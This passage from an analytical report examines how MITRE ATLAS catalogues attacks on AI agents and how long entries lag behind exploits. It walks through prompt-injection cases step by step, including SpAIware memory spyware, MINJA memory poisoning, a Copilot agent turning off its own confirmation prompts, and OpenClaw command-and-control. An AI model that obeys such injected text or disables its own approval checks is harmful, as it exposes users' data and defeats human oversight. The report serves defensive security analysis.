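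The researchers also showed that the instructions could spread. ChatGPT could collect addresses from the victim's mailbox and send the same malicious email to them, and the recipients' own assistants might then retrieve it. Morris II spread in a similar way in 2024, but that test used an assistant set up for the purpose rather than a widely used product. The instructions could also alter ChatGPT's memory, so deleting the original email might not end the attack.

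## Agent memory, conversation threads and configuration

An attacker who changes an agent's memory or settings can keep affecting the agent long after the email or web page used in the attack is gone. MITRE and Zenity added two entries for this in September 2025: AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), which has the sub-techniques Memory and Thread, and Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081).

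MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the technique as manipulating the context that an agent's model uses to change the agent's behaviour persistently. The attacker usually inserts text through prompt injection. AML.T0080 and AML.T0081 describe where the text or change goes afterwards.

| Where | What the attacker adds or changes | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
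| Thread (AML.T0080.001) | Instructions in a conversation | At each later turn of that conversation | Until the conversation ends or the text no longer fits in the context |
| Memory (AML.T0080.000) | A false fact or an instruction, saved as a note about the user | In later conversations | Until someone deletes the note |
| Configuration (AML.T0081) | The system prompt, data sources, tool settings or safety settings | Whenever an agent uses that configuration | Until someone restores it |

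A user can usually escape a poisoned thread by starting a new conversation. But some threads run for weeks, and MITRE D3FEND's *Thread* points out that models with larger context windows keep old instructions for longer. Threads can also have several users. In a shared chat channel, one person's malicious message may affect the agent's answers to everyone. An attacker with stolen API keys can type into the thread directly, so they may not need to plant a document.

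Memory lasts longer than a conversation thread. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, it is typically a database for each user, and the user controls it through normal conversation, for example by asking the assistant to remember a preference. Attackers exploit this because a model that can save a note at the user's request can also save one in response to instructions on a web page.

### Why persistence makes an injection worse

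If an injected instruction gets into memory, it has a new chance to work in every later conversation. Suppose the model follows a saved instruction in one conversation out of ten, independently each time. Over 30 conversations, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The attacker can also steal what the user writes after the attack.

Saving the text can also hide where it came from. While the assistant is reading a web page, its software can identify the page as untrusted and restrict the assistant's tools, as MITRE recommends in AML.M0030. A week later, the context may contain only a short note among the user's genuine preferences. Unless the software recorded that the note came from a web page, it has no basis for applying the restriction.

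### SpAIware

Johann Rehberger used ChatGPT's memory to build lasting spyware in 2024. OpenAI had introduced the memory feature that February, and The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that it reached users of the free and main paid versions at the start of September. Rehberger named the attack SpAIware. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how it worked in the Mac app:

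1. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a document or web page that contained Rehberger's instructions.
2. ChatGPT followed them and saved a memory that told it to leak conversations through an image's web address, as in the 2023 plugin attack.
3. The app loaded the image, which could be invisible, and so sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server.
4. In every new conversation, the software added the memory to the context and the leak started again, even if the user never went back to the page.

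Rehberger had reported the image leak to OpenAI in April 2023, and that December OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran in the user's app, and at first only the web version had it. The Mac and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 launched with the same flaw.

In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue, not a security concern. The next month Rehberger sent a demonstration of the full attack, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

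The fix stopped the image from sending the conversation out, but a web page could still make ChatGPT save a memory. Users were still exposed to false information and to any new way of getting data out. OpenAI's original classification looks like a mistake, because a planted memory does limited harm by itself but makes any later leak continuous.

The ZombieAgent attack of September 2025 showed that ChatGPT's memory was still vulnerable. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes one version in which the user shared a file with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT saved the file's instructions to its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering any question.

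These were demonstrations, but people have since tried to poison memories for profit. The website Automation Switch reports that over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence assistants' memories for promotion. It dates Microsoft's post to February 2026. Some of the prompts were in links that opened an assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many succeeded.

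PromptRiskDB's May 2026 copy still labels Memory as demonstrated. The label looks out of date unless MITRE does not count a company's marketing department as a threat actor.

### MINJA

Some agents store records of past tasks instead of notes about a user. When a new request arrives, the software finds the most similar old requests and copies them into the context, along with the agent's reasoning for each. The model treats these records as examples to imitate.

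*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user could plant false examples in an agent's memory just by asking questions. The attack, called MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory and that the attacker can't edit it directly or alter anyone else's requests.

Each record is a pair (q, R), where q is a request and R is the agent's reasoning. For a new request, the software retrieves k records, so the model receives (q₁, R₁), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), followed by the new request. In the experiments, k was 3, 4 or 5. The attacker's aim is to make the agent handle requests about one thing, such as patient A, as if they were about another, such as patient B. It works like this:

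1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look at patient B's data.
2. The agent repeats the false explanation in its reasoning and then looks up patient B. The researchers call the repeated explanation a bridging step, because it connects a question about A to an answer about B. The software saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with part of the explanation removed. The agent can now imitate the record from the previous round, so it needs less prompting to reason in the same way.
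4. After four or five cuts, none of the explanation is left in the question. The saved record contains a normal question about patient A and reasoning that leads to patient B.
5. Another user asks about patient A. The software retrieves the false records because the questions are similar, and the agent imitates them.

The attacker has to shorten the false explanation gradually because a long one would make the saved question harder to retrieve, just as added instructions can make a planted email harder to retrieve.

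Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of targets, such as two patients or two products, in each of six set-ups. For each pair, they mixed 15 malicious requests (10 for the exam questions) with harmless ones from other users.

| Agent's task and the attacker's aim | Model | Malicious requests that planted a false record | Later requests that went wrong as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical database: swap patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
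| Medical database: swap drugs | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping: swap products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping: swap products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions: change the answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions: change the answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2% of the malicious requests planted a record and 76.8% of later requests went wrong. The agents' performance on unrelated requests fell by less than two percentage points, except on the exam questions, where it fell by ten. A company that checked only its agent's general performance would probably miss the attack.

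The memories in these tests were small, though, with 50 harmless requests in the medical and shopping tests and 30 in the exam test. For three of the patient pairs, the success rate dropped from 68.9% with 25 harmless requests to 31.1% with 100. The rate stayed above 80% in the drug and shopping tests. A busy hospital would have far more than 100 records, so the patient result in particular may not carry over.

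Many products also don't meet the assumption that users share a memory. Dong and colleagues cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone" as an example of sharing, but that setting controls whether OpenAI may train its models on a user's conversations. It doesn't put one user's memories into another user's context. An attacker could get around separate memories by taking over an account, as they suggest, but someone who controls the victim's account can often do damage more directly.

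The false records are hard to filter out. When GPT-4o checked incoming requests for attacks using instructions written for the medical agent, it caught 131 of 135 malicious requests in the patient test but none of 135 in the shopping test. With more general instructions, it caught 53 of the malicious shopping requests but also wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about patients.

Memory is probably a better ATLAS label for MINJA than RAG Poisoning, because the agent writes the false records itself during its normal work. The match isn't exact, since MITRE describes memory as specific to a user, while MINJA needs a shared memory, and its retrieval by similarity is closer to RAG Poisoning.

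### Changing an agent's settings

An agent's configuration includes its system prompt, data sources, tools and rules for when it must ask permission. MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to any of these. The changes outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. One altered file could therefore affect a whole team, rather than the single user affected by a planted ChatGPT memory.

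The clearest example from 2025 is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot in the email attacks. Rehberger noticed that when the assistant worked as an agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, it could create and change project files without asking the user. These included the project's settings file, where an experimental setting could turn off all requests for confirmation.

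Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack that combined these features. An attacker put instructions in something Copilot would read, such as source code or a web page. Copilot changed the setting, which took effect at once, and then ran the attacker's commands on the developer's computer without asking. Rehberger showed that the attacker could use this to install malware. The malware could then add the same instructions to the developer's other projects, so the attack could spread as colleagues downloaded them.

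Rehberger also hid the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times but was less reliable. Models often refused to follow such text, and VS Code usually showed a warning about the characters.

One of the main defences against injection is to require a person to approve each dangerous action. The flaw shows that this doesn't help if the agent can turn the requirement off, so the setting has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write to.

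Protecting that setting alone wouldn't have been enough, because Rehberger found that Copilot could also edit a file of automated tasks and add malicious MCP servers to the project. Developers often use several agents in the same folder, so one agent might loosen another's restrictions. Rehberger recommends that a person approve file changes before the agent makes them.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, released a fix in August. At least one other researcher had also reported it, which suggests it was not very hard to find. In CVE (2025), the flaw has the highest impact ratings for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the victim's system. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, noted no exploitation as of 13 August.

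### Reading an agent's settings

An attacker can also learn a lot from a configuration without changing it. Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) has three sub-techniques:

- Embedded Knowledge (AML.T0084.000): finding out which data sources the agent can use.
- Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001): finding out which tools it has, and so what it can do and how data might get out.
- Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002): finding out what starts the agent, such as a keyword, an incoming email or a new document.

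An attacker targeting the building firm's assistant would want to know about the indexed files, the email tool and the employee's habit of asking for a summary each morning.

*Discover AI Agent Configuration* lists three ways to learn how an agent is configured: opening its dashboard, reading its files, or asking it what tools it has. A company can restrict access to the dashboard and files, but it's harder to stop the agent from answering because the tool descriptions are in the model's context. In the Copilot Studio attack, outsiders got the agent's answers by email.

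Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) covers stealing the passwords and keys that an agent uses to log in to other services. An agent that reads someone's mail and posts in their chat channels needs access to both, and many agents keep the keys in a settings file. An attacker who reads the file can use those services without going through the agent, so restrictions on the agent's tools no longer protect the services.

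This entry overlaps with AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting. If a hijacked agent uses a file-reading tool to open its own settings file, an analyst could reasonably choose either entry. *AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0002.002) covers cases where the attacker finds the configuration file in public. The practical advice for all three is much the same, which is to keep keys out of files that the agent or a stranger can read and to give each key as little access as possible.

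### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a personal agent formerly called ClawdBot, was a good early test of the 2025 entries. It runs on the user's own computer, connects to services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025. It had more than 100,000 GitHub stars by 3 February 2026, when McCauley, Schulz and colleagues published their analysis for HiddenLayer, *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*.

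MITRE ATLAS's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), published on 9 February, covers four cases, all the work of security researchers. Cunningham and Dotter call it the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report.

On 25 January, Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet (AML.CS0048). PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* records that the panels displayed a configuration file with unencrypted keys for services including Anthropic, Telegram and Slack. O'Reilly could also type requests to the agents, and one agent disclosed its system prompt. With the keys, an attacker could have downloaded people's private conversations or sent messages in their names.

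The next day's case (AML.CS0049) was O'Reilly's poisoned skill, a type of add-on. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but O'Reilly seems to have inflated this count through a flaw in the registry to show how easily a skill could look popular. Far fewer users ran it.

The third case, dated 1 February, began with an ordinary web flaw, CVE-2026-25253 (AML.CS0050). A user clicked a link, and code on the page stole the token that gave access to their copy of OpenClaw. According to PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, the code then turned off confirmation requests and made the agent run commands outside its isolated environment. Unlike the GitHub Copilot attack, this one changed the agent's settings without prompt injection, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented it.

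HiddenLayer's attack, dated 3 February, used prompt injection and a configuration change (AML.CS0051). A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page. The page contained an injection that imitated the markers OpenClaw used to separate parts of the context, and OpenClaw ran the researchers' script without asking for approval. The script added instructions to a file of recurring tasks, which OpenClaw checked every 30 minutes by default and copied into the system prompt of every new conversation. The instructions were to fetch new commands from the researchers' server and carry them out.

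Criminals were also targeting OpenClaw users. McCauley and colleagues report that several skills published around this time contained instructions for OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords from Macs. They also found more than 17,000 OpenClaw gateways, the programs that control the agent, reachable from the internet. About a third of the exposed servers ran versions that predated the fix for the one-click attack. The gateways weren't necessarily open to anyone, since OpenClaw required a login by default.

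### How well the 2025 entries fitted

MITRE most often saw direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the recurring techniques chokepoints that attackers rely on. Four demonstrations against one product, OpenClaw, are thin evidence for what attackers in general rely on. Still, the four-month-old entry Modify AI Agent Configuration already described a central step in two of the four cases. MITRE's table of OpenClaw's weaknesses also includes Context Poisoning, Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, and the 2025 entries for collecting data and sending it out.

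Some of the labels fit less well. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* shows that MITRE recorded the change to the configuration file and also filed HiddenLayer's attack under Thread, because the instructions appeared in every new thread. But MITRE defines Thread as covering changes that last for the rest of one conversation, and these lasted because of the file. MITRE also labels the injection Direct when OpenClaw loads it from the file, although the researchers never typed it into a conversation.

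MITRE says that it discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw. It doesn't list the seven, and its table mixes new entries with old ones and leaves some of the new ones out. Three can be identified with reasonable confidence:

- Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0104), for uploading something like O'Reilly's skill.
- Escape to Host, for getting an agent to run commands outside its isolated environment. AICSR lists this and the previous entry as additions from February 2026.
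- AI Agent (AML.T0108), for using someone's agent to receive and carry out an attacker's orders. MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) dates it to 30 January.

The identifiers from AML.T0104 to AML.T0108 would account for five if MITRE created them all for this investigation. One of these, AML.T0107, corresponds to an ATT&CK technique for exploiting software flaws to get past defences. The remaining two may be sub-techniques, which MITRE numbers under their parent techniques. Malicious Link, which is in the table, is a likely candidate. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation is also in the table, but Zenity describes it as part of a different update.

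"Unique to OpenClaw" is an odd description, because ATT&CK already had Escape to Host for ordinary software and MITRE says all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. The identifiable additions mostly concern how an attacker reaches the agent or gets from it to the rest of the computer. The 2025 entries already covered most of what happened to the agent between those steps. AI Agent (AML.T0108) filled the most important gap, since ATLAS had entries for keeping control of an agent but none for using it as a remote-controlled tool. Rehberger had raised this possibility in 2024 with SpAIware, which showed that a planted memory could keep an assistant in contact with an attacker's server.

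MITRE lists six defences against memory and thread poisoning, including Memory Hardening (AML.M0031) and limits on what the agent may do. It also identifies a fault in OpenClaw, which stored the user's commands, web pages and the output of skills in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of which to trust. Labelling each memory with its source would let the software trust a note from a web page less in later conversations.

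The table lists only "Still Under Investigation" under mitigations for three techniques: Malicious Link, Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB's copy still had no mitigation linked to Modify AI Agent Configuration or to AI Agent.

McCauley and colleagues compare the problem in the configuration entry to one in ordinary software, where a common policy prevents a program from changing the instructions it is running. For an agent, this policy would mean keeping the system prompt, skills and tool settings where the agent can't edit them, and having the user approve any changes. This would be somewhat less convenient, because OpenClaw's users may want an agent that can add to its own skills and task list. The policy would have blocked the Copilot attack. It would also have kept HiddenLayer's instructions out of later conversations if it covered the commands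 the agent ran as well as its own file edits.

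## Who contributed the entries

Going by public credits, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, took part in 26 (63%) of the 41 language-model and agent entries that ATLAS published by November 2025. Most of the entries on retrieval and agents came from Zenity, including Modify AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE used for two of the four OpenClaw attacks. Microsoft worked with MITRE on the October 2023 entries, and companies in MITRE's Secure AI project supplied two entries and some supporting material in 2024.

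### Microsoft and the wider community

MITRE announced the October 2023 entries as joint work with Microsoft. Other companies, researchers and government bodies gave feedback. More than 100 organisations take part in ATLAS as a whole, but MITRE doesn't say how many of them commented on these entries. It also doesn't say whether its own staff or Microsoft's wrote the first drafts.

Users and security researchers discovered the three incidents that MITRE cited as evidence. None of the three was an attack on a Microsoft product. Microsoft's products became much more prominent in ATLAS once Zenity began contributing.

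### The Secure AI project

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense does security research with member organisations. It started the Secure AI project in 2024 with 15 participants, including banks, security vendors, a hospital group, Microsoft and Intel. Colter and colleagues list four new techniques from the project. Two are the hallucination entries. The other two, which aren't specific to language models, cover acquiring web domains for use in an attack and corrupting a dataset so that people stop trusting it.

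Colter and colleagues don't credit any of the four to a particular member. What they do credit to members is mostly examples and warnings:

| Member | What it supplied | Where it fits in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | The case of Pliny the Prompter, who regularly posts jailbreaks of new models and publishes a collection of methods | LLM Jailbreak, an entry from 2023 |
| Standard Chartered | A warning that attackers who can edit a model's weights can switch off its safety training | LLM Jailbreak, which now covers changes to weights |
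| Booz Allen Hamilton | Material on finding out whether a text was in a model's training data | Infer Training Data Membership, an existing technique |
| Intel | The case for logging access to models | AI Telemetry Logging, a new mitigation |
| HiddenLayer | A demonstration of ransomware hidden inside an image-recognition model | No new technique in the 2024 list |

Of these contributions, Colter and colleagues connect only Intel's to a new item in the catalogue, which is a defence. HiddenLayer contributed more to the language-model entries later, when its attacks on Claude and OpenClaw became case studies.

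The project also built a website where trusted organisations can report AI incidents and receive anonymised reports from others. Unlike vendor research, this could bring in attacks that victims would never publish. It is hard to tell how much the website has affected the public entries, because the reports are confidential.

### Zenity's matrix

Zenity's catalogue grew out of attacks on Microsoft Copilot that its researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. According to Zenity Labs' *TTPs.ai for GenAI-Targeted Attacks*, Microsoft first responded by blocking the researchers' prompts, which did little because others were easy to find. The researchers wanted to describe what an attack does at each stage, so that defenders could look for that behaviour instead of the wording of prompts. On 3 October, Zenity (2024) launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, a free catalogue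 inspired by ATLAS.

The two catalogues differ in scope. Zenity Labs set out to document security research rather than observed criminal attacks, because it wanted to describe the threats before criminals used them. It also included harm that a confused AI causes without an attacker. MITRE describes its techniques as things that "adversaries" do, so an agent that deletes files by mistake has no obvious place in ATLAS.

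Anyone can propose changes or new files for Zenity's matrix on the project's GitHub page, *AI Agents Attack Matrix* (mbrg, 2024), and an edit appears on the website once a maintainer accepts it. By June 2025, when the matrix had already been renamed, other GitHub users had made nine copies of the project. People without direct access normally make a copy before proposing a change, so there were probably few outside editors.

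### From Citation Manipulation to Citations

One of the entries Zenity contributed to ATLAS in March 2025 covers the misleading citation in the Copilot bank-details attack. Zenity Labs calls the technique Citation Manipulation and says attackers use it "to add trustworthiness to their social engineering attack". Zenity Labs lists the same three variants as ATLAS, but describes the last one as the right citation for the wrong data.

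In ATLAS the entry is Citations (AML.T0067.000). MITRE made two changes of substance:

- It dropped the reference to social engineering. The entry can therefore cover a false citation that only hides where an answer came from, as well as one meant to persuade someone to make a payment.
- It replaced "wrong data" with data that the adversary provided. This rules out a case where the model correctly cites a file that happens to contain an old account number.

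The entry is under LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation in both versions, but MITRE added a sentence to that parent entry about how such tricks help an attacker avoid detection by users.

These edits are sensible but modest. Other entries changed less. MITRE's 2026 definition of RAG Databases and the first paragraph of Discover AI Agent Configuration match Zenity's autumn 2025 text word for word. The matches don't prove that MITRE accepted Zenity's text unchanged, because Zenity published its lists to announce the ATLAS releases and may have copied definitions that MITRE had already edited. Citation Manipulation is a better test because Zenity's name for it differs from the one in ATLAS, which suggests that Zenity was using its own wording.

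MITRE also decided which contributed techniques to add. In March 2025, Zenity Labs said that many of its techniques were going into ATLAS and that the rest were still under consideration.

### Reconciling the counts

In March 2025 (on the 20th, according to Zenity Labs), Zenity announced that it had contributed 8 techniques and 4 sub-techniques, but it listed only 3 of the sub-techniques. The fourth is almost certainly System Prompt (AML.T0069.002), which has the same parent as two of the others and the same creation date in MITRE's data file, 12 March. MITRE added 13 language-model entries that month, and the only one Zenity doesn't claim is LLM Prompt Self-Replication, the entry for the email worm Morris II.

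Zenity's 14 autumn entries are 7 techniques and 7 sub-techniques. Zenity doesn't claim Triggered, the fifteenth entry on MITRE's list, so the estimate below doesn't credit Zenity with it. Zenity may still have helped with it, since MITRE describes the new agent material in general as a collaboration with Zenity, and Triggered refers readers to Activation Triggers, one of Zenity's entries.

| Source | Entries | Share |
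|---|---|---|
| MITRE and Microsoft, with community feedback (October 2023) | 7 | 17% |
| Secure AI (autumn 2024) | 2 | 5% |
| Zenity (March 2025) | 12 | 29% |
| Zenity (September 2025) | 14 | 34% |
| No outside contributor named | 6 | 15% |

This section covers the 41 entries from AML.T0051 to AML.T0094 that appeared by November 2025 and that MITRE's data file marks as applying only to generative or agentic AI. The shares come from matching each entry to the public announcements. Six entries have no named contributor: Triggered, LLM Prompt Self-Replication, LLM Response Rendering, Manipulate User LLM Chat History, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, and Delay Execution of LLM Instructions.

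Zenity's share depends somewhat on which entries one counts. It falls to 60% if the count includes Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM and Drive-by Compromise, two relevant entries that MITRE marks as applying to business computer systems in general. Excluding sub-techniques gives Zenity 15 of 27, or 56%. Zenity also contributed to five entries that MITRE created in November and December 2025 and published in its first release of 2026. Four of them apply only to agents, and adding those four raises Zenity's share to 67%.

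These figures measure only who took part. MITRE and Zenity developed the entries together, and a public credit doesn't show how much of the final text came from each.

Secure AI's share is the least certain. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in the phase that ended in April 2026, but they don't list them. ATLAS grew by at least 45 entries between September 2025 and May 2026, so the figure may cover everything MITRE added in that period, including Zenity's entries, and can't simply be added to Zenity's total. If Secure AI contributed all six entries that have no named contributor, its share of the 41 would be 20%.

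### Vendors and the threats they define

Zenity has a commercial interest in what ATLAS contains. In its article on the 2026 release, Zenity tells security managers that buyers increasingly check whether a product's detections match ATLAS techniques, and that alignment with such frameworks is becoming "a procurement signal". It also suggests that companies measure their AI security by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques that their monitoring covers. On that measure, a product that detected only Zenity's 26 entries would cover 63% of the 41, while a competing product that was excellent at stopping jailbreaks might cover one of them.

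Zenity demonstrated several of these threats on working Microsoft products, and a company that spends its time breaking into agents likely knows a lot about how to do it. A security vendor is more likely to influence which attacks get detailed treatment than to contribute imaginary threats.

The catalogue shows signs of vendor interest. ATLAS has separate sub-techniques for discovering the markers and the keywords that the bank-details attack relied on, but only one entry for hundreds of kinds of jailbreak, and it had none for poisoned tools until 2026. Vendor interest can't explain every difference, since there are good reasons to keep jailbreaks in one entry. But if Zenity's researchers had spent 2024 attacking coding assistants instead of an office assistant, the March 2025 entries would probably have covered document search less and code and settings files more.

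Still, the entries have proved useful beyond Copilot. MITRE used RAG Poisoning for the attack on Slack AI and LLM Prompt Crafting for the ChatGPT plugin leak, neither of which was Zenity's work. Commercial interests within ATLAS also differ. Microsoft helped found ATLAS and belongs to Secure AI, but it is unlikely to have welcomed a prominent case study about its own assistant giving out a thief's bank details.

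Outsiders can also contribute. MITRE runs a GitHub page and a Slack channel that anyone can join, and MITRE's *ATLAS Data* explains that the ATLAS website accepts case studies as uploaded files. The site automatically checks a file's structure, but MITRE's staff have to judge whether the attack happened as described. MITRE accepted at least one outside submission in this period, a case study in the September 2025 release that it attributes to a user. Open submission helps only if people use it, though, and most victims have reasons to keep quiet about attacks, while a vendor can pay staff to document them.

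MITRE also expects evidence. It describes ATLAS as based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations, and the March 2025 entries came with a case study. This makes it hard for a vendor to add a threat that appears only in its marketing. But a vendor can still choose which product to attack and then supply both the case study and the techniques, as Zenity did with Copilot. The standard is also somewhat flexible, since MITRE labels AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, one of Zenity's entries from November 2025, as only feasible.

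In the July 2026 data, two of Zenity's 26 entries are realized, compared with three of the seven from October 2023. Some of the difference is probably due to age, because criminals have had two more years to use the older techniques. Some of it comes from Zenity's decision to document research ahead of real attacks, which was reasonable when companies were adopting agents so quickly.

Zenity has since drawn on real attacks too. One of its entries in the first 2026 release, AI Service API (AML.T0096), uses SesameOp as its case study. SesameOp is malware that received commands through OpenAI's service so that they looked like normal traffic. Microsoft published the original analysis in November 2025. MITRE labels the technique "realized".

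MITRE's checks seem good at keeping out invented threats but much weaker at correcting an uneven choice of targets, because editing can improve a definition but can't supply research that nobody has done. Contributions from companies that run agents, and from victims, would help more.

### Changes in 2026

Secure AI has made such contributions easier to send. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the project built new submission workflows that let anyone in the community propose techniques and mitigations as well as case studies. A hospital that found a gap in the catalogue could now suggest an entry without first building a rival matrix as Zenity did.

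The project's membership grew from 15 to 16, as five members left and six joined. The list no longer includes BlueRock, Cato Networks, HiddenLayer, Intel or FS-ISAC, a body through which financial companies share information about threats. The new members are Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens and Sopra Steria. The number of banks rose from three to five, so organisations that have to defend AI systems and buy the products are better represented. Zenity does not appear on either list.

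## How long after the exploits the entries appeared

For ten well-known attacks on language models and agents, the median time from the first public demonstration to a specific ATLAS entry was 11.5 months. The lags ranged from about a month to almost two years. Other reasonable choices of start date and of what counts as an entry lower the median to 7.5 months, or even 2.5.

### Ten attacks and their lags

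A lag here is the number of months between the first public demonstration of an attack and the first ATLAS release with an entry written for it. The release months come from MITRE's updates page, the data file and, for the last row, AICSR.

| Attack | First public demonstration | ATLAS entry | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | October 2023 | 13 |
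| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | October 2023 | 8 |
| Hijacking a ChatGPT plugin | May 2023 | LLM Plugin Compromise | October 2023 | 5 |
| Stealing data through a displayed image | May 2023 | LLM Response Rendering | April 2025 | 23 |
| Poisoning retrieved documents | February 2024 | RAG Poisoning | March 2025 | 13 |
| Self-copying prompts | March 2024 | LLM Prompt Self-Replication | March 2025 | 12 |
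| Poisoning an assistant's memory | May 2024 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | September 2025 | 16 |
| Poisoning an MCP tool | April 2025 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | March 2026 | 11 |
| Changing an agent's settings | August 2025 | Modify AI Agent Configuration | September 2025 | 1 |
| Publishing a poisoned OpenClaw add-on | January 2026 | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | February 2026 | 1 |

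Each lag, in months, is 12 times the difference in years plus the difference in months. For the displayed image, that is 12 × (2025 − 2023) + (4 − 5) = 23. The dates give only the month and year, so any lag could be off by up to a month. From shortest to longest, the lags are 1, 1, 5, 8, 11, 12, 13, 13, 16 and 23 months. The median is 11.5 months, halfway between the fifth and sixth lags, and the mean is 10.3 months.

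Some of the start dates are debatable. The first row starts in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could make GPT-3 ignore its instructions. The image row starts with Rehberger's plugin demonstration, although he had privately reported the problem to OpenAI a month earlier. The memory row starts when Rehberger showed that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. Starting it with the full spyware attack in September 2024 would cut the lag to 12 months but would not change the median.

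The end date for tool poisoning is also uncertain. MITRE created the entry on 30 March 2026 but may not have published it until April, which would make the lag 12 months. Using the narrower entry on publishing a poisoned tool, which came out in February, would make the lag 10 months. The median lag is between 11 and 12 months in either case.

The OpenClaw row fits least well because a poisoned add-on is a form of tool poisoning, which Invariant Labs had demonstrated nine months earlier. Without that row, the median is 12.

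The table could have included other attacks. For example, Rehberger developed delayed tool invocation against Google's assistant in November 2023, and MITRE published the matching entry two years later. Adding it would also raise the median to 12 months. So the figure of about a year doesn't depend on any one row. But ten attacks are a small sample, and the lags aren't independent. Three of the entries came out together in October 2023, two in March 2025 and two in September 2025, so the table is closer to six observations than to ten.

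### Other ways to measure the lag

Measuring the delay from the first demonstration may be unfair to MITRE when that demonstration was a laboratory experiment, because ATLAS is supposed to describe attacks on real systems, and many attacks that work in a paper never work on a product. The alternative is to measure from the first attack on a working product in MITRE's case studies.

This changes three rows:

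- For direct injection, the first such case is the attack on MathGPT in January 2023, so the lag falls from 13 months to 9.
- For poisoned documents, it is the Copilot bank-details attack of August 2024, and the lag falls from 13 months to 7.
- For self-copying prompts, it is probably ZombieAgent, which Radware demonstrated on ChatGPT in September 2025. The entry was already six months old by then, so the lag is −6.

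The median on this measure is 7.5 months.

The lag can also be measured from each exploit to the first ATLAS entry that an analyst could have used for it, even a broad one. When researchers published the email worm Morris II in March 2024, ATLAS already covered indirect injection and data leakage, and an analyst could have recorded the attack with those two labels. The same is true of the attacks on memory and settings, which began with an injection. AI Supply Chain Compromise, a much older entry, would have covered the poisoned tools. The lags for these five attacks fall to zero. The lag for the image attack falls to five months, because the October 2023 entries covered both the injection and the leak in general terms.

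The gap between *PoisonedRAG* and its ATLAS entry remains 13 months. The prompt injection entry didn't fit the attack because most of the planted texts contained only false information, with no instructions to the model.

| What is measured | Lags in order, in months | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration to a specific entry | 1, 1, 5, 8, 11, 12, 13, 13, 16, 23 | 11.5 |
| First attack on a working product to a specific entry | −6, 1, 1, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 16, 23 | 7.5 |
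| First public demonstration to any entry that fits | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 8, 13, 13 | 2.5 |

The best way to measure the delay depends on what someone uses ATLAS for. An analyst filing a report on an attack needs only a correct label, even if it is broad, and MITRE provided such labels fairly quickly.

A developer deciding what to check before launching a product needs more than that. In 2024 they could read in ATLAS that a web page might contain instructions for an assistant and that the assistant might leak data. Neither entry included the step that would have closed the leak, which was to stop the chat window from loading images from unknown sites. A developer could also know about indirect injection without knowing that an injected instruction can survive in memory after the user closes the conversation. The first two measures are more informative for planning, and by those measures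 the typical lag is between seven months and a year.

### Attacks that are still waiting

The table includes only attacks that have an ATLAS entry. Some published attacks still have none, and leaving them out probably makes the median delay too low.

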